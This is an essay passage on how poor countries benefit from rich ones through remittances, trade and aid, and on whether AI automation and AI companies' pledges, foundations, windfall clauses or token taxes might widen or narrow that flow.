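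African governments also want to keep samples and data under national or regional control, so that companies must agree to share their products before getting access. Indonesia, speaking for a group of countries, told the November round that "no country wants its response to the next pandemics to depend on charity", as reported in Cullinan's *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (2026).

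That round, the ninth, ended on 13 November with progress but no agreement. According to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026), negotiators plan to meet again in January, February and March and hope to finish in time for the WHO's assembly in May 2027. The United States, where Pfizer and Moderna are based, left the WHO in January 2026.

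## Remittances, trade and migration

Aid, charity and donated vaccines all depend on someone deciding to give. Poor countries have gained far more from rich countries' growth by selling them things, mainly labour and the goods their workers make.

Remittances, the money migrants send home, are the easiest part of this to measure. In 1990 low- and middle-income countries received about $30 billion, a little over half of what the rich democracies then gave in aid. In 2024 they received $653 billion, about three times as much as aid, according to the World Bank's *Cutting the cost of sending money home*. Remittances therefore rose roughly ninefold after inflation. World Bank economists estimated that over the last decade of that period, remittances grew by 57 per cent while foreign direct investment, the money companies put into businesses abroad, fell by 41 per cent. In both 2023 and 2024 remittances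 exceeded aid and foreign investment combined, according to *Developments in global remittance flows and implications for sustainable development* (Huang, 2025).

Migrants sent home $728.6 billion in 2025, according to the UN's International Fund for Agricultural Development, as reported in Global Issues' *Money sent home by migrants nearly doubles in a decade* (2026). Some 220 million people sent the money to about 1.1 billion relatives, or roughly $660 per relative. Direct official aid to the least developed countries was less than $28 per person that year.

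These figures are approximate. Huang puts the 2024 total at nearly $700 billion, while the World Bank puts it at $653 billion. *The Geography of Remittances* (Clemens 2026) warns that the data have got worse in recent years. Some of the recorded growth since 1990 is money that people used to send through informal channels. Bangladesh, for example, has drawn transfers into its banks by rewarding people who use them. But recording errors are very unlikely to explain a ninefold rise.

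The poorest countries have shared in the growth of remittances. Those eligible for the World Bank's cheapest loans received about $40 billion in 2005 and $189 billion in 2024, according to the World Bank's *Tracking the changing role of foreign direct investment and remittances*. India and Mexico together still received more than all of these countries. The poorest countries received only $66.3 billion in foreign investment in 2024, about 4 per cent of the world total.

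### Why remittances rise without generosity

The total that migrants send home is the product of three things:

remittances = number of migrants × average earnings × share of earnings sent home

Growth in the host country raises migrants' employment and wages. When American restaurants and building firms are busy, they hire more Hondurans and pay them more, and money reaches Honduras whether or not American voters care about the country. The generosity comes from the migrants. Inter-American Dialogue (2026) estimates that Latin Americans in the United States sent home about 18 per cent of their income in 2025, up from 15 per cent, while the rich democracies gave 0.26 per cent of their national income in aid.

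Remittances to several Central Asian countries reached record levels in the first half of 2025 because Russia was short of workers and wages there were rising. Remittances to Samoa stopped growing when Australia and New Zealand needed fewer workers. Gulf oil money also created jobs for millions of foreigners, as Dunne describes, but many of them had to leave when oil prices collapsed in 2020. Migrants in the United Arab Emirates sent $58 billion abroad in 2024, equal to about a third of all the aid that rich democracies gave the following year.

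Remittances have also grown faster than income. Worldwide, they rose from $128 billion in 2000 (Voronoi, *Remittances Have Surpassed Foreign Direct Investment in Many Countries*) to $856 billion in 2024, while world income in current dollars a little more than tripled. That implies an elasticity of about 1.6, though better recording of remittances inflates this estimate. Aid from the rich democracies has never risen like this over so long a period.

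More migration explains only part of the recent growth in remittances. Between 2016 and 2025, remittances to low- and middle-income countries rose by 94 per cent and the number of migrants from those countries rose by 28 per cent, so the average migrant sent about 52 per cent more. American prices rose by about a third over the same period, which accounts for most of the increase per migrant.

Families spend about three-quarters of remittances on immediate needs such as food and shelter. Huang cites a study of 130 developing countries in which a 10 per cent increase in remittances per person went with a 1.3 per cent fall in poverty. At that rate, doubling remittances would go with a fall of about 9 per cent. This is a correlation, and the fall is modest for so much money. One likely reason is that the poorest families can rarely afford to send anyone abroad.

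### Fees, taxes and deportations

In early 2025, sending $200 cost an average of 6.4 per cent worldwide and close to 9 per cent to sub-Saharan Africa, compared with a United Nations target of 3 per cent. If every transfer cost the world average, reaching the target would leave families with about $25 billion more a year, nearly as much as the least developed countries receive in direct aid. The true saving would be smaller because large transfers cost proportionally less.

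The United States, the largest source of remittances, has begun to tax them. Since 1 January 2026, senders have owed 1 per cent on transfers paid for with cash, a money order or a cashier's check (IRS, 2026). Huang cites an estimate that the tax will reduce remittances from the United States by about 1.6 per cent and raise at most $1 billion a year. Those remittances totalled $103 billion in 2024, so families abroad would lose about $1.6 billion, more than the Treasury would collect. Tennessee has added its own charge of $10 on transfers under $500, with a further 2 per cent on larger ones (Pizzolato, 2026, *Tennessee remittance tax adds to Trump's immigration crackdown*). On a typical transfer of $300, the state charge is $10 and the federal tax is $3.

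Immigration policy could matter much more than either tax. The Inter-American Dialogue expected deportations and lower migration to reduce the number of senders by 750,000 in 2026, and Huang cites a forecast that remittances to Latin America would fall that year to more than 10 per cent below their 2024 level. That forecast looks too pessimistic so far. Remittances to the region reached a record $173.7 billion in 2025 and were still growing in early 2026, though more slowly, according to the Inter-American Development Bank (2026). Fear of deportation may have raised the total, because migrants sent savings home while they still could. They cannot do that every year, and a fall would hurt countries such as Honduras and El Salvador, where remittances are equivalent to 30 and 28 per cent of GDP.

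### Exports and the fall in extreme poverty

Remittances are small compared with what poor countries have earned through their own growth. By the World Bank's current measure, about 2.3 billion people lived in extreme poverty in 1990, and roughly 800 million do now. China accounts for well over half of the fall. Aid to China never reached 1 per cent of its national income, while its exports rose from about a seventh of GDP in 1990 to more than a third in 2006.

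Matthew Yglesias argues in The Argument that after Britain, almost every country that grew rich started by making textiles and clothing. This requires many workers and simple machines, and even a badly paid factory job can be better than subsistence farming. Countries then move into more complicated goods. Those that started later have advanced faster, Korea faster than Japan and China faster than Korea, because they could import machines and methods that others had already developed.

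Vietnam provides unusually direct evidence that exports reduce poverty. In 2001 a trade agreement cut the average American tariff on Vietnamese goods from about 23 per cent to under 3 per cent. The economist Brian McCaig found that over the next few years poverty fell faster in the provinces whose industries gained most from the cut.

But exports explain less of the fall in poverty than Yglesias's account suggests. About half of the fall in China's poverty between 1981 and 2001 came in the first few years, when the government let families farm their own plots and sell more of what they grew. Martin Ravallion and Shaohua Chen of the World Bank found that, over those two decades, growth in farming did far more for the poor than growth in industry, and foreign trade had little short-term effect. India has also greatly reduced extreme poverty since 2011 without a boom in manufactured exports,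 although a change in its household survey exaggerates the improvement.

Exports were probably the main route out of poverty in East Asia after 1990 and one of several elsewhere, though nobody has a reliable figure for how much of the worldwide fall in poverty they caused. Transfers played a minor part in the largest reductions. Aid helped some countries get started, and American money paid for most of South Korea's imports in the 1950s, but South Korea grew rich later, when it was exporting.

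### How full automation would close this route

In today's economy, machines need workers. A standard simplified equation for a country's output is

output = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

Here K is capital (machines, buildings and equipment), L is the number of workers, and A measures how well the country uses both. An extra unit of capital adds

(A ÷ 3) × (L ÷ K)^(2/3)

An extra machine adds more output where there are more workers to use each machine. If workers in a poor country have an eighth as much capital each as workers in a rich one, and productivity (A) is the same, an extra machine adds four times as much output there (8^(2/3) = 4). Investors therefore have a reason to build factories in the poor country, and wages rise as they do. In practice, A is lower in poor countries, for reasons such as unreliable electricity or weak courts, so the advantage is smaller and many countries never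 attract the factories.

Now suppose that machines can do everything workers do. Output becomes simply

output = A × K

An extra machine adds the same output, A, however many people live nearby, so cheap labour no longer attracts investment, and a country's income depends on how much capital its people own. Trammell and Patel therefore expect catch-up growth to slow or end, a point they credit to the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who made it in 2021.

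Suppose a rich country has $200,000 of capital per person and a poor one has $5,000. If both amounts grow by 10 per cent a year for twenty years, they reach about $1.35 million and $34,000. The rich country is still 40 times as wealthy. The poor one has nearly seven times as much capital per person as before, but that is an average, and its poorest people own almost none. They would have to live on wages, and no employer would pay a person more than it costs to run a machine that does the same job.

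Trammell and Patel write that poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones for about 75 years. But Michael Kremer and colleagues found in 2021 that poorer countries began to grow faster as a group only around the turn of the century. If Kremer and his colleagues are right, automation would end a fairly recent trend that was never very secure.

Yglesias reaches the same conclusion by looking at buyers. People may go on paying for a human yoga teacher, but they don't care who makes their socks, so robots will take the whole sock market once they are cheaper. He thinks the case for immigration would weaken too. Voters in rich countries accept foreign workers largely because the economy needs them, and office workers who lose their jobs to AI would compete for the manual work that migrants do now. Immigrants without jobs would need welfare, which Yglesias describes as redistribution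 from voters to non-voters. The number of migrants and their earnings, both terms in the remittance formula, would fall.

### Why poor countries might gain anyway

AI has so far replaced office work more easily than physical work, which could favour poor countries. The reasoning comes from the Heckscher–Ohlin model, which economists have used for about a century to study how trade affects wages. In this model, countries export goods that rely on the resources they have in plenty. Bangladesh has many workers with little schooling and exports shirts, while Germany has many engineers and exports machine tools. Because both sell in the same world market, trade pushes pay for each kind of work towards the same level everywhere. Rich countries have higher average wages because more of their workers are skilled.

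If AI can do skilled work in unlimited amounts, pay for that work falls. Manual work becomes relatively scarce, so its pay rises. Most of the world's manual workers live in poor countries, so average wages in rich and poor countries move closer together.

Profits from AI have the opposite effect. The table's assumptions are that a fifth of the world's people live in rich countries, that average incomes there start at five times those in poor countries, and that AI then brings everyone's wage to $10,000.

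| AI profits per person worldwide | Share owned by poor countries | Average income, rich countries | Average income, poor countries | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 5% | $57,500 | $10,625 | 5.4 |
| $10,000 | 20% | $50,000 | $12,500 | 4.0 |
| $30,000 | 5% | $152,500 | $11,875 | 12.8 |
| $30,000 | 20% | $130,000 | $17,500 | 7.4 |

Wages are equal in every row, so the whole difference comes from the size of the profits and who owns them. Poor countries now own only a few per cent of the world's AI capital. The share they would need to narrow the gap depends on the starting point. If rich countries began only one and a half times as rich as poor countries, with profits of $10,000 per person, poor countries would need to own about two-thirds of it.

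The model leaves out a lot. Differences in skill explain only about half of the income gap between countries, and the same work pays very differently in Lagos and London. AI might also make skilled workers more productive instead of replacing them, which would help the countries where most of them live.

Cheap AI could also raise incomes in poor countries, even without exports. The Center for Global Development's *A New Industrial Revolution* suggests that AI tutors could train engineers and that live translation could let people sell services abroad. It also found that richer countries' exports come from industries more exposed to AI, but exposure can mean either job losses or higher productivity. Yglesias himself allows that AI might help poor countries build industries for their own customers by replacing expensive foreign expertise.

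Farming may be the most promising case. Most of the world's very poor people live in the countryside, and China's early success came from better harvests. A farmer who gets good advice on seeds, pests and prices can grow more whether or not anyone abroad needs her labour. But she needs access to that advice, and in low-income countries around 2021, only about a fifth of people had recently used the internet and fewer than half had electricity.

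Robots and data centres also need metals, energy and land. Trammell and Patel reply that natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of world income, and that foreigners own much of what poor countries have, including about half in South Africa. That is a good argument about inequality but a weaker one about poverty. If world income grew tenfold, 5 per cent of it would equal half of today's world income, and a small part of that could end extreme poverty.

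Demand for raw materials would not help every poor country. Congo has cobalt, but many others have little that a robot factory needs. Korinek and Stiglitz warn that new technology may reduce the need for raw materials as well as labour. Yglesias adds that if machines do the mining, a government can collect the revenue without needing its people, which makes seizing power more profitable and gives rulers less reason to share the money.

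### What decides between the two cases

Much depends on how soon robots follow office software. The Heckscher–Ohlin result holds while machines replace skilled workers but not manual workers. In a 2022 paper, Cristian Alonso and colleagues modelled robots that replace unskilled workers and found that the gap between rich and poor countries widened. Poor countries could have time to save and invest if robots came twenty years after office software, but if they came only three years after, few companies would build a garment factory that robots would soon make obsolete.

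In the meantime, ageing rich countries may want more migrants for care, farm and building work. India could still lose remittances, because much of their recent growth came from skilled workers in fields such as technology and finance.

Trammell and Patel's argument also holds only if automation is complete or very nearly complete. They accept that if people remain essential for some important goods and services, demand for labour could soar and workers' share of income could even rise. Poor countries have most of the world's workers, so they would then be in a strong position if they could sell this work across borders or their people could migrate.

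Who benefits from AI also depends on its price. If many companies compete to supply it, the price should fall towards the cost of electricity and chips, and most of the benefit will go to users, including those in poor countries. If a few companies can keep prices high, the benefit will go to their shareholders, nearly all of whom live in rich countries.

If wages did disappear, remittances would depend on who received the income that replaced wages. Under Sam Altman's proposed fund, a Honduran who had become an American citizen would receive about $13,500 a year. If they sent 15 per cent of it home, that would be about $2,000, compared with the roughly $3,300 that the average migrant sends now. A Honduran migrant without American citizenship would get nothing from the fund and would have no wages to send home.

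## What AI companies and their owners have pledged and given

If machines take over most paid work, poor countries will depend heavily on the machines' owners. Some of those owners have already promised to give away much of their wealth, but little of the money has reached charities so far. Most of the grants with published amounts have gone to American community groups or medical research.

### OpenAI's cap on profits and what replaced it

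OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money but capped their returns. Early investors could make up to 100 times what they put in, and all further profits would go to the nonprofit. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander guessed the plan was to pay out those profits as a universal basic income. When OpenAI proposed dropping the cap in December 2024, he feared that investors would keep the wealth and everyone else would get some ordinary charity instead of a basic income.

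In October 2025, after negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company and kept control of it.

Whether the new deal is better for the public depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. If investors had put in $10 billion, all under the 100-fold cap, they could have taken out at most $1 trillion.

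| Total paid out to all owners | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | nothing | $130 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $20 trillion | $19 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

In this example, the foundation does better with the shares until total payouts pass about $1.35 trillion, and far worse after that. The real caps were more complicated, because later investors had lower ones. The foundation also has a right to extra shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would narrow the difference. Still, OpenAI gave up the arrangement that would have shared the most if AI wealth becomes enormous, as the abundance assumption supposes. In exchange, the foundation now has a large asset that it would not have had under the cap.

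At the end of 2025 that asset was worth about $167 billion, according to a tax filing obtained by The New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The total includes $140.2 billion of shares and $26.8 billion for the right to more shares. The foundation is now the largest charity in the United States by assets, up from about $14 million a year earlier.

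Nearly all of this wealth is on paper. To spend much of it, the foundation would have to sell shares in a company that is not yet publicly traded, and those shares could lose value. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) appeared alongside a report that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in November, no higher than two months earlier.

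### What the foundation has paid for

The OpenAI Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, or roughly 0.02 per cent of its assets at the end of that year. In March 2026 its chair, Bret Taylor, said in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

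That is fast growth for an organisation that was still hiring for more than 20 jobs in August. But it would have to spend about $8.4 billion a year if the 5 per cent rule for private foundations applied to it, which it does not. It has also promised $25 billion, with no deadline, for curing diseases and for "AI resilience" (protection against harms from AI).

| Programme | Amount | Main recipients |
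|---|---|---|
| People-First AI Fund, 2025 | $50 million | American community groups |
| People-First AI Fund, 2026 | $50 million | 163 American nonprofits |
| Public Data for Health | over $125 million | Medical researchers |
| City services, with the Rockefeller Foundation | $50 million | Cities chosen through a worldwide call |
| Weather forecasts for small farmers | $60 million | Farmers in low- and middle-income countries |

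Almost all the money granted in 2025 stayed in the United States. OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports that $40.5 million went to 208 American groups that December. An advisory commission had proposed the fund after consulting American nonprofits while OpenAI was seeking approval for its restructuring. People who could influence that approval were therefore among the first to benefit, much as voters were when welfare states grew.

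The research grants could help people anywhere. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes open data on how drugs move through the body, records from failed drug programmes, and work towards personalised cancer vaccines. Poor countries might eventually get better drugs from this, but personalised cancer treatment is likely to reach them late. Taylor's plan also mentions underfunded diseases that kill many people, but it reserves no share of the money for poor countries.

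The clearest benefit to them so far is the farming programme. OpenAI Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* (2026) sets a goal of bringing weather and crop-disease forecasts to 100 million farmers in three years, mostly by mobile phone. That works out at 60 cents a farmer, which is possible because AI models need far less computing power than traditional forecasting and many farmers already have phones. Toler reports in *AIM for Scale receives $10 million to bring AI-powered weather services* that one recipient will help governments in South and Southeast Asia and East Africa run such services.

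The cheap-goods version of the abundance assumption depends on projects like this. India's government set a precedent in 2025, when it sent AI-based monsoon forecasts to about 38 million farmers. But reaching 100 million farmers is still a target, and a forecast is worth little to someone who cannot afford seed or fertiliser. The $60 million is only 6 per cent of what the foundation has approved, close to the 5 per cent of all American giving that goes to international charities, though other grants may raise the foundation's share.

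OpenAI the company and the Gates Foundation are jointly committing $50 million to *Horizon 1000*, a separate project on AI for health care in Africa, beginning in Rwanda. The sum includes technology and technical support as well as cash.

### Anthropic's pledges

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh the public interest against profit but does not require them to give any profit away. No foundation owns part of the company, and the trust that can elect most of its directors has no financial stake.

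Anthropic's owners have instead made personal pledges. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that all the company's co-founders had pledged to donate 80 per cent of their wealth. He wrote that employees had also pledged shares worth billions of dollars and that the company would match their gifts. The founders' pledge is eight times the 10 per cent that Scott Alexander relied on, and goes well beyond the Giving Pledge.

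Forbes has estimated that each of the seven founders owns a little under 2 per cent of Anthropic. Four-fifths of their combined stake is worth about $10 billion for every $100 billion of the company's value. At the $380 billion valuation of February 2026, they would give about $38 billion. That is roughly what the American government cut from its annual aid in 2025, so the gift would offset about one year of the cut.

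The founders' pledge is a public statement of intent, and nobody could sue them for breaking it. The employees' gifts are firmer where staff have already transferred their shares. Anthropic first offered to add three shares for every one an employee gave, on up to half of that person's holding. It later offered newer staff a one-for-one match on up to a quarter. Many such donors use a donor-advised fund, an account that belongs to a charity and from which the donor recommends grants. They cannot take the money back, but they face no deadline for recommending grants.

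Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public. Until it does, founders and staff have few chances to turn their shares into cash, so it is too early to judge them by how much they have given.

The pledge also leaves open who will get the money. Amodei criticises wealthy people, especially in technology, who dismiss philanthropy as useless or fraudulent, and he cites the lives saved in poor countries by the Gates Foundation and PEPFAR. Many early Anthropic employees also have ties to effective altruism, a movement that urges people to give where the evidence suggests they can do the most good. It has sent a great deal of money to malaria nets and other cheap ways of saving lives in Africa. But its members also give to animal welfare and to reducing the risks of AI, and people who work on AI may find those risks more urgent than malaria.

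### Google, Meta and xAI

None of the other large American developers has made a promise on this scale about its AI profits. Before Google went public in 2004, its founders made a smaller promise, to devote about 1 per cent of its equity and profits to philanthropy "in some form". One per cent of the 2025 profits of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would be about $1.3 billion. The phrase "in some form" meant the company could count staff time and free services as well as cash, so it is hard to say whether it has kept the promise.

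Meta has no such commitment, but in 2015 its controlling shareholder, Mark Zuckerberg, and his wife, Priscilla Chan, said they would give away 99 per cent of their Facebook shares during their lives. They put the shares into a private company, which can invest for profit and fund political causes as well as make grants. The company has focused on American education and, increasingly, on using AI to study biology.

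Elon Musk, who founded xAI, signed the Giving Pledge in 2012. In several years, his foundation has given away less than the legal minimum of 5 per cent of its assets, and in 2023 it fell short by more than $400 million. xAI began as a public benefit corporation but dropped that status in 2024. Musk also led the team that began closing USAID, so people who become extremely rich from technology do not reliably want to help the global poor.

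### The Windfall Clause

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a way to make such promises binding. An AI company would sign a contract, well before it was enormously profitable, to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. The threshold would be a percentage of world output, so it would rise as the world economy grew.

The proposal relies on companies being uncertain about how much they will earn. A company that thinks it has a small chance of earning trillions gives up little by promising to share them, and it may immediately gain goodwill from governments and staff. Making the same promise after earning the trillions would be very expensive.

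Suppose a company gives nothing on profits below 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent of profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent, 20 per cent of profits between 1 and 10 per cent, and half of anything higher. World output is now about $120 trillion, so the first two thresholds are $120 billion and $1.2 trillion. A company with profits of $3 trillion would owe

1% × ($1.2 trillion − $120 billion) + 20% × ($3 trillion − $1.2 trillion) ≈ $371 billion

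| Yearly profits | Share of world output | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.04% | nothing |
| $150 billion | 0.125% | $0.3 billion |
| $1.2 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| $3 trillion | 2.5% | $371 billion |

The $371 billion is more than twice all official aid in 2025. But a company earning $150 billion, more than Alphabet made that year, would owe almost nothing. The clause is designed for an extreme outcome and would do little for the poor if AI makes many companies moderately richer.

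Foreigners would be eligible for the money, since the purpose is to benefit humanity as a whole, but the contract would still have to say who decides where it goes and give someone the right to sue. Britain's aid target was easy to abandon partly because nobody outside Parliament could enforce it, and a contract with an independent trust could avoid that weakness. The contract could not stop shareholders from moving profits into another company, or a government from taxing them first. No leading AI company has publicly signed such a clause.

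### Taxes and public wealth funds

Governments can compel companies to pay more fully than donors or contracts can. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write, which AI companies already bill for. At a rate of 10 per cent, an AI company would owe the government ten cents for each dollar of tokens a customer bought. The tax would apply only to final use, so a business that bought AI to make something else would not pay it.

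An AI company could understate how many tokens it had sold, so Irwin and colleagues propose that the cloud provider running the model check the count. If that failed, the provider would apply an average rate for that type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model's inner workings. People who run a model on their own computers would be harder to tax.

The customer's country would collect the tax, even if the data centre and the company's shareholders were elsewhere. Kenya could therefore tax Kenyans' use of ChatGPT. A tax on computing power would be collected where the chips are, so most of the revenue would go to the United States, China and a few other countries.

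A token tax would let poor countries keep some money that would otherwise go abroad, but would not transfer much to them. If a country of 50 million people spent $100 million a year on taxable AI services, a 10 per cent tax would raise $10 million, or 20 cents per person. Companies would probably pass part of the tax on to their customers.

Irwin and colleagues acknowledge the objection that the countries with the leading AI companies could veto the idea. Experience with similar taxes supports this objection. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on the revenue of large digital companies after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Kenya or Bangladesh would have much less power than Canada to resist such pressure.

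Public wealth funds could share far more money, because a government fund that owned part of the AI companies would grow with them. The American plans described earlier would pay only American citizens, but a fund's rules could reserve a share for people abroad. One per cent of the $3.4 trillion a year in Sam Altman's proposal would be $34 billion, more than donor governments gave directly to the least developed countries in 2025. No leading American proposal includes such a share, and it would face the same budget politics as aid.

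### Whether foreigners have a claim

Donors usually treat what they send abroad as a gift they can reduce when they like. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026), Iason Gabriel and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, so the argument comes partly from inside the industry.

A family of London surgeons developed forceps for difficult births in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than a century, while a great many women and babies died for lack of them. In 1959 a Volvo engineer invented the modern seat belt, and the company let every other carmaker use it free, which saved a great many lives. Both the family and Volvo could have chosen otherwise.

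Gabriel and Kasirzadeh support their claim with five arguments, based on human rights, the duty to do good, the luck of where people are born, the shared human knowledge behind every invention, and injustice in the world economy. The first argument is that people have a right to food, health care and education, so if a technology is the only way or the best practical way to provide these things, people who lack them have a claim to it. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights already includes a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits.

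They acknowledge that this argument covers some technologies better than others, leaves open whether companies or governments owe the duty, and loses force once people's basic needs are met. They also think AI is not yet necessary for most basic rights. They hope the five arguments together cover the gaps in each one.

The last limit matters little for the very poor, whose basic needs are far from met. The bigger difficulty is that governments accepted the right to share in science in 1948, but poor people have gained little from it since. East Germans received so much after reunification because they had rights that courts would enforce. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say they offer no detailed plan for turning their moral claim into a similarly enforceable right.

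### Sharing access to AI

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), by Claire Dennis and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI and elsewhere, sorts the practical options into three groups. Rich countries and companies can share the resources needed to build AI (such as chips and data), give people access to finished AI systems, or share the money made from AI. The paper also distinguishes three motives for sharing: economic development, helping countries control their own technology, and geopolitical advantage.

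Sharing AI's benefits to promote development would favour the poorest countries, while sharing them for geopolitical reasons would favour useful allies. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, expect geopolitical motives to prevail and describe benefit-sharing as "another form of soft power rivalry, like foreign aid". Policy has since moved in that direction. In July 2025 Trump ordered his officials to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips to software, and the same month China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation that would help developing countries.

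Rivalry has some benefits for poor countries, since Western aid was higher during the Cold War than in the decade after it. But Wiaterek and Snoeij point out that middle-sized powers have a smaller role in AI than in aid. Norway and Sweden could decide on their own to be generous donors, but they do not make frontier AI models or the chips that run them. They therefore cannot share these in the same way, and recipients have fewer suppliers to choose from. Large poor countries such as India, OpenAI's second-largest market, may be able to bargain, but Malawi has nothing comparable to offer.

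Katya Klinova, who works on AI for development at a United Nations innovation lab, doubts that access to AI will be enough. An AI that can design drugs may never be used on diseases of the poor if nobody pays for that work. She wants funders to commission AI for problems that markets ignore, working with the people who have those problems. She notes that smartphones have reached villages that still lack sanitation, so cheap technology does not always bring the other things people need. She objects to relying on redistribution because it requires powerful people to remain willing to share.

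### How much could reach poor countries

Some AI wealth already belongs to charities, so the hopeful case doesn't depend only on pledges. The OpenAI Foundation owns its shares, and charity law prevents OpenAI's investors from taking them back. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, early investors in Anthropic who have long funded global health, have given their stake to charity, so any growth in its value will go to good causes. The OpenAI Foundation's head of life sciences, Jacob Trefethen, came from their grantmaking organisation. Vota (2026) calculates in *A Tsunami of AI Philanthropy Money Is Coming. Are You Ready?* that three foundations built on AI money would give about $17 billion a year if they paid out 5 per cent of their assets.

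That condition is far from certain to be met, because the OpenAI Foundation is approving grants at less than 1 per cent a year. The next table uses different assumptions about where Vota's $17 billion might go.

| Share going to poor countries | Amount per year | Compared with the 2025 American aid cut |
|---|---|---|
| 6%, like the OpenAI Foundation's farming grants | $1.0 billion | 3% |
| 50% | $8.5 billion | 22% |
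| 100% | $17 billion | 45% |

Even if these foundations gave their entire 5 per cent annual payout to poor countries, it would not make up for one government's aid cut. They would need about $3.5 trillion in assets for that payout to equal all official aid in 2025, ten times what they have, going by Vota's figure. AI fortunes could conceivably grow that much, and their owners would then matter more to the world's poor than any government.

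Earlier pledges give reason for caution. Most American signers of the Giving Pledge who have died had not fulfilled it. Promises backed by a single company's shares can also fail suddenly. In 2022 a fund financed by the owners of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who were also effective altruists, planned to give at least $100 million in its first year. When the exchange collapsed that November, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised.

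OpenAI and Anthropic are much more substantial businesses than FTX was, and their donors may well be more sincere than most billionaires. But poor countries would still rely on a few hundred people in one part of California, whose wealth rises and falls together. Charities that depend on this money might also hesitate to campaign for taxes on AI companies, even though such taxes could one day raise far more than the gifts.
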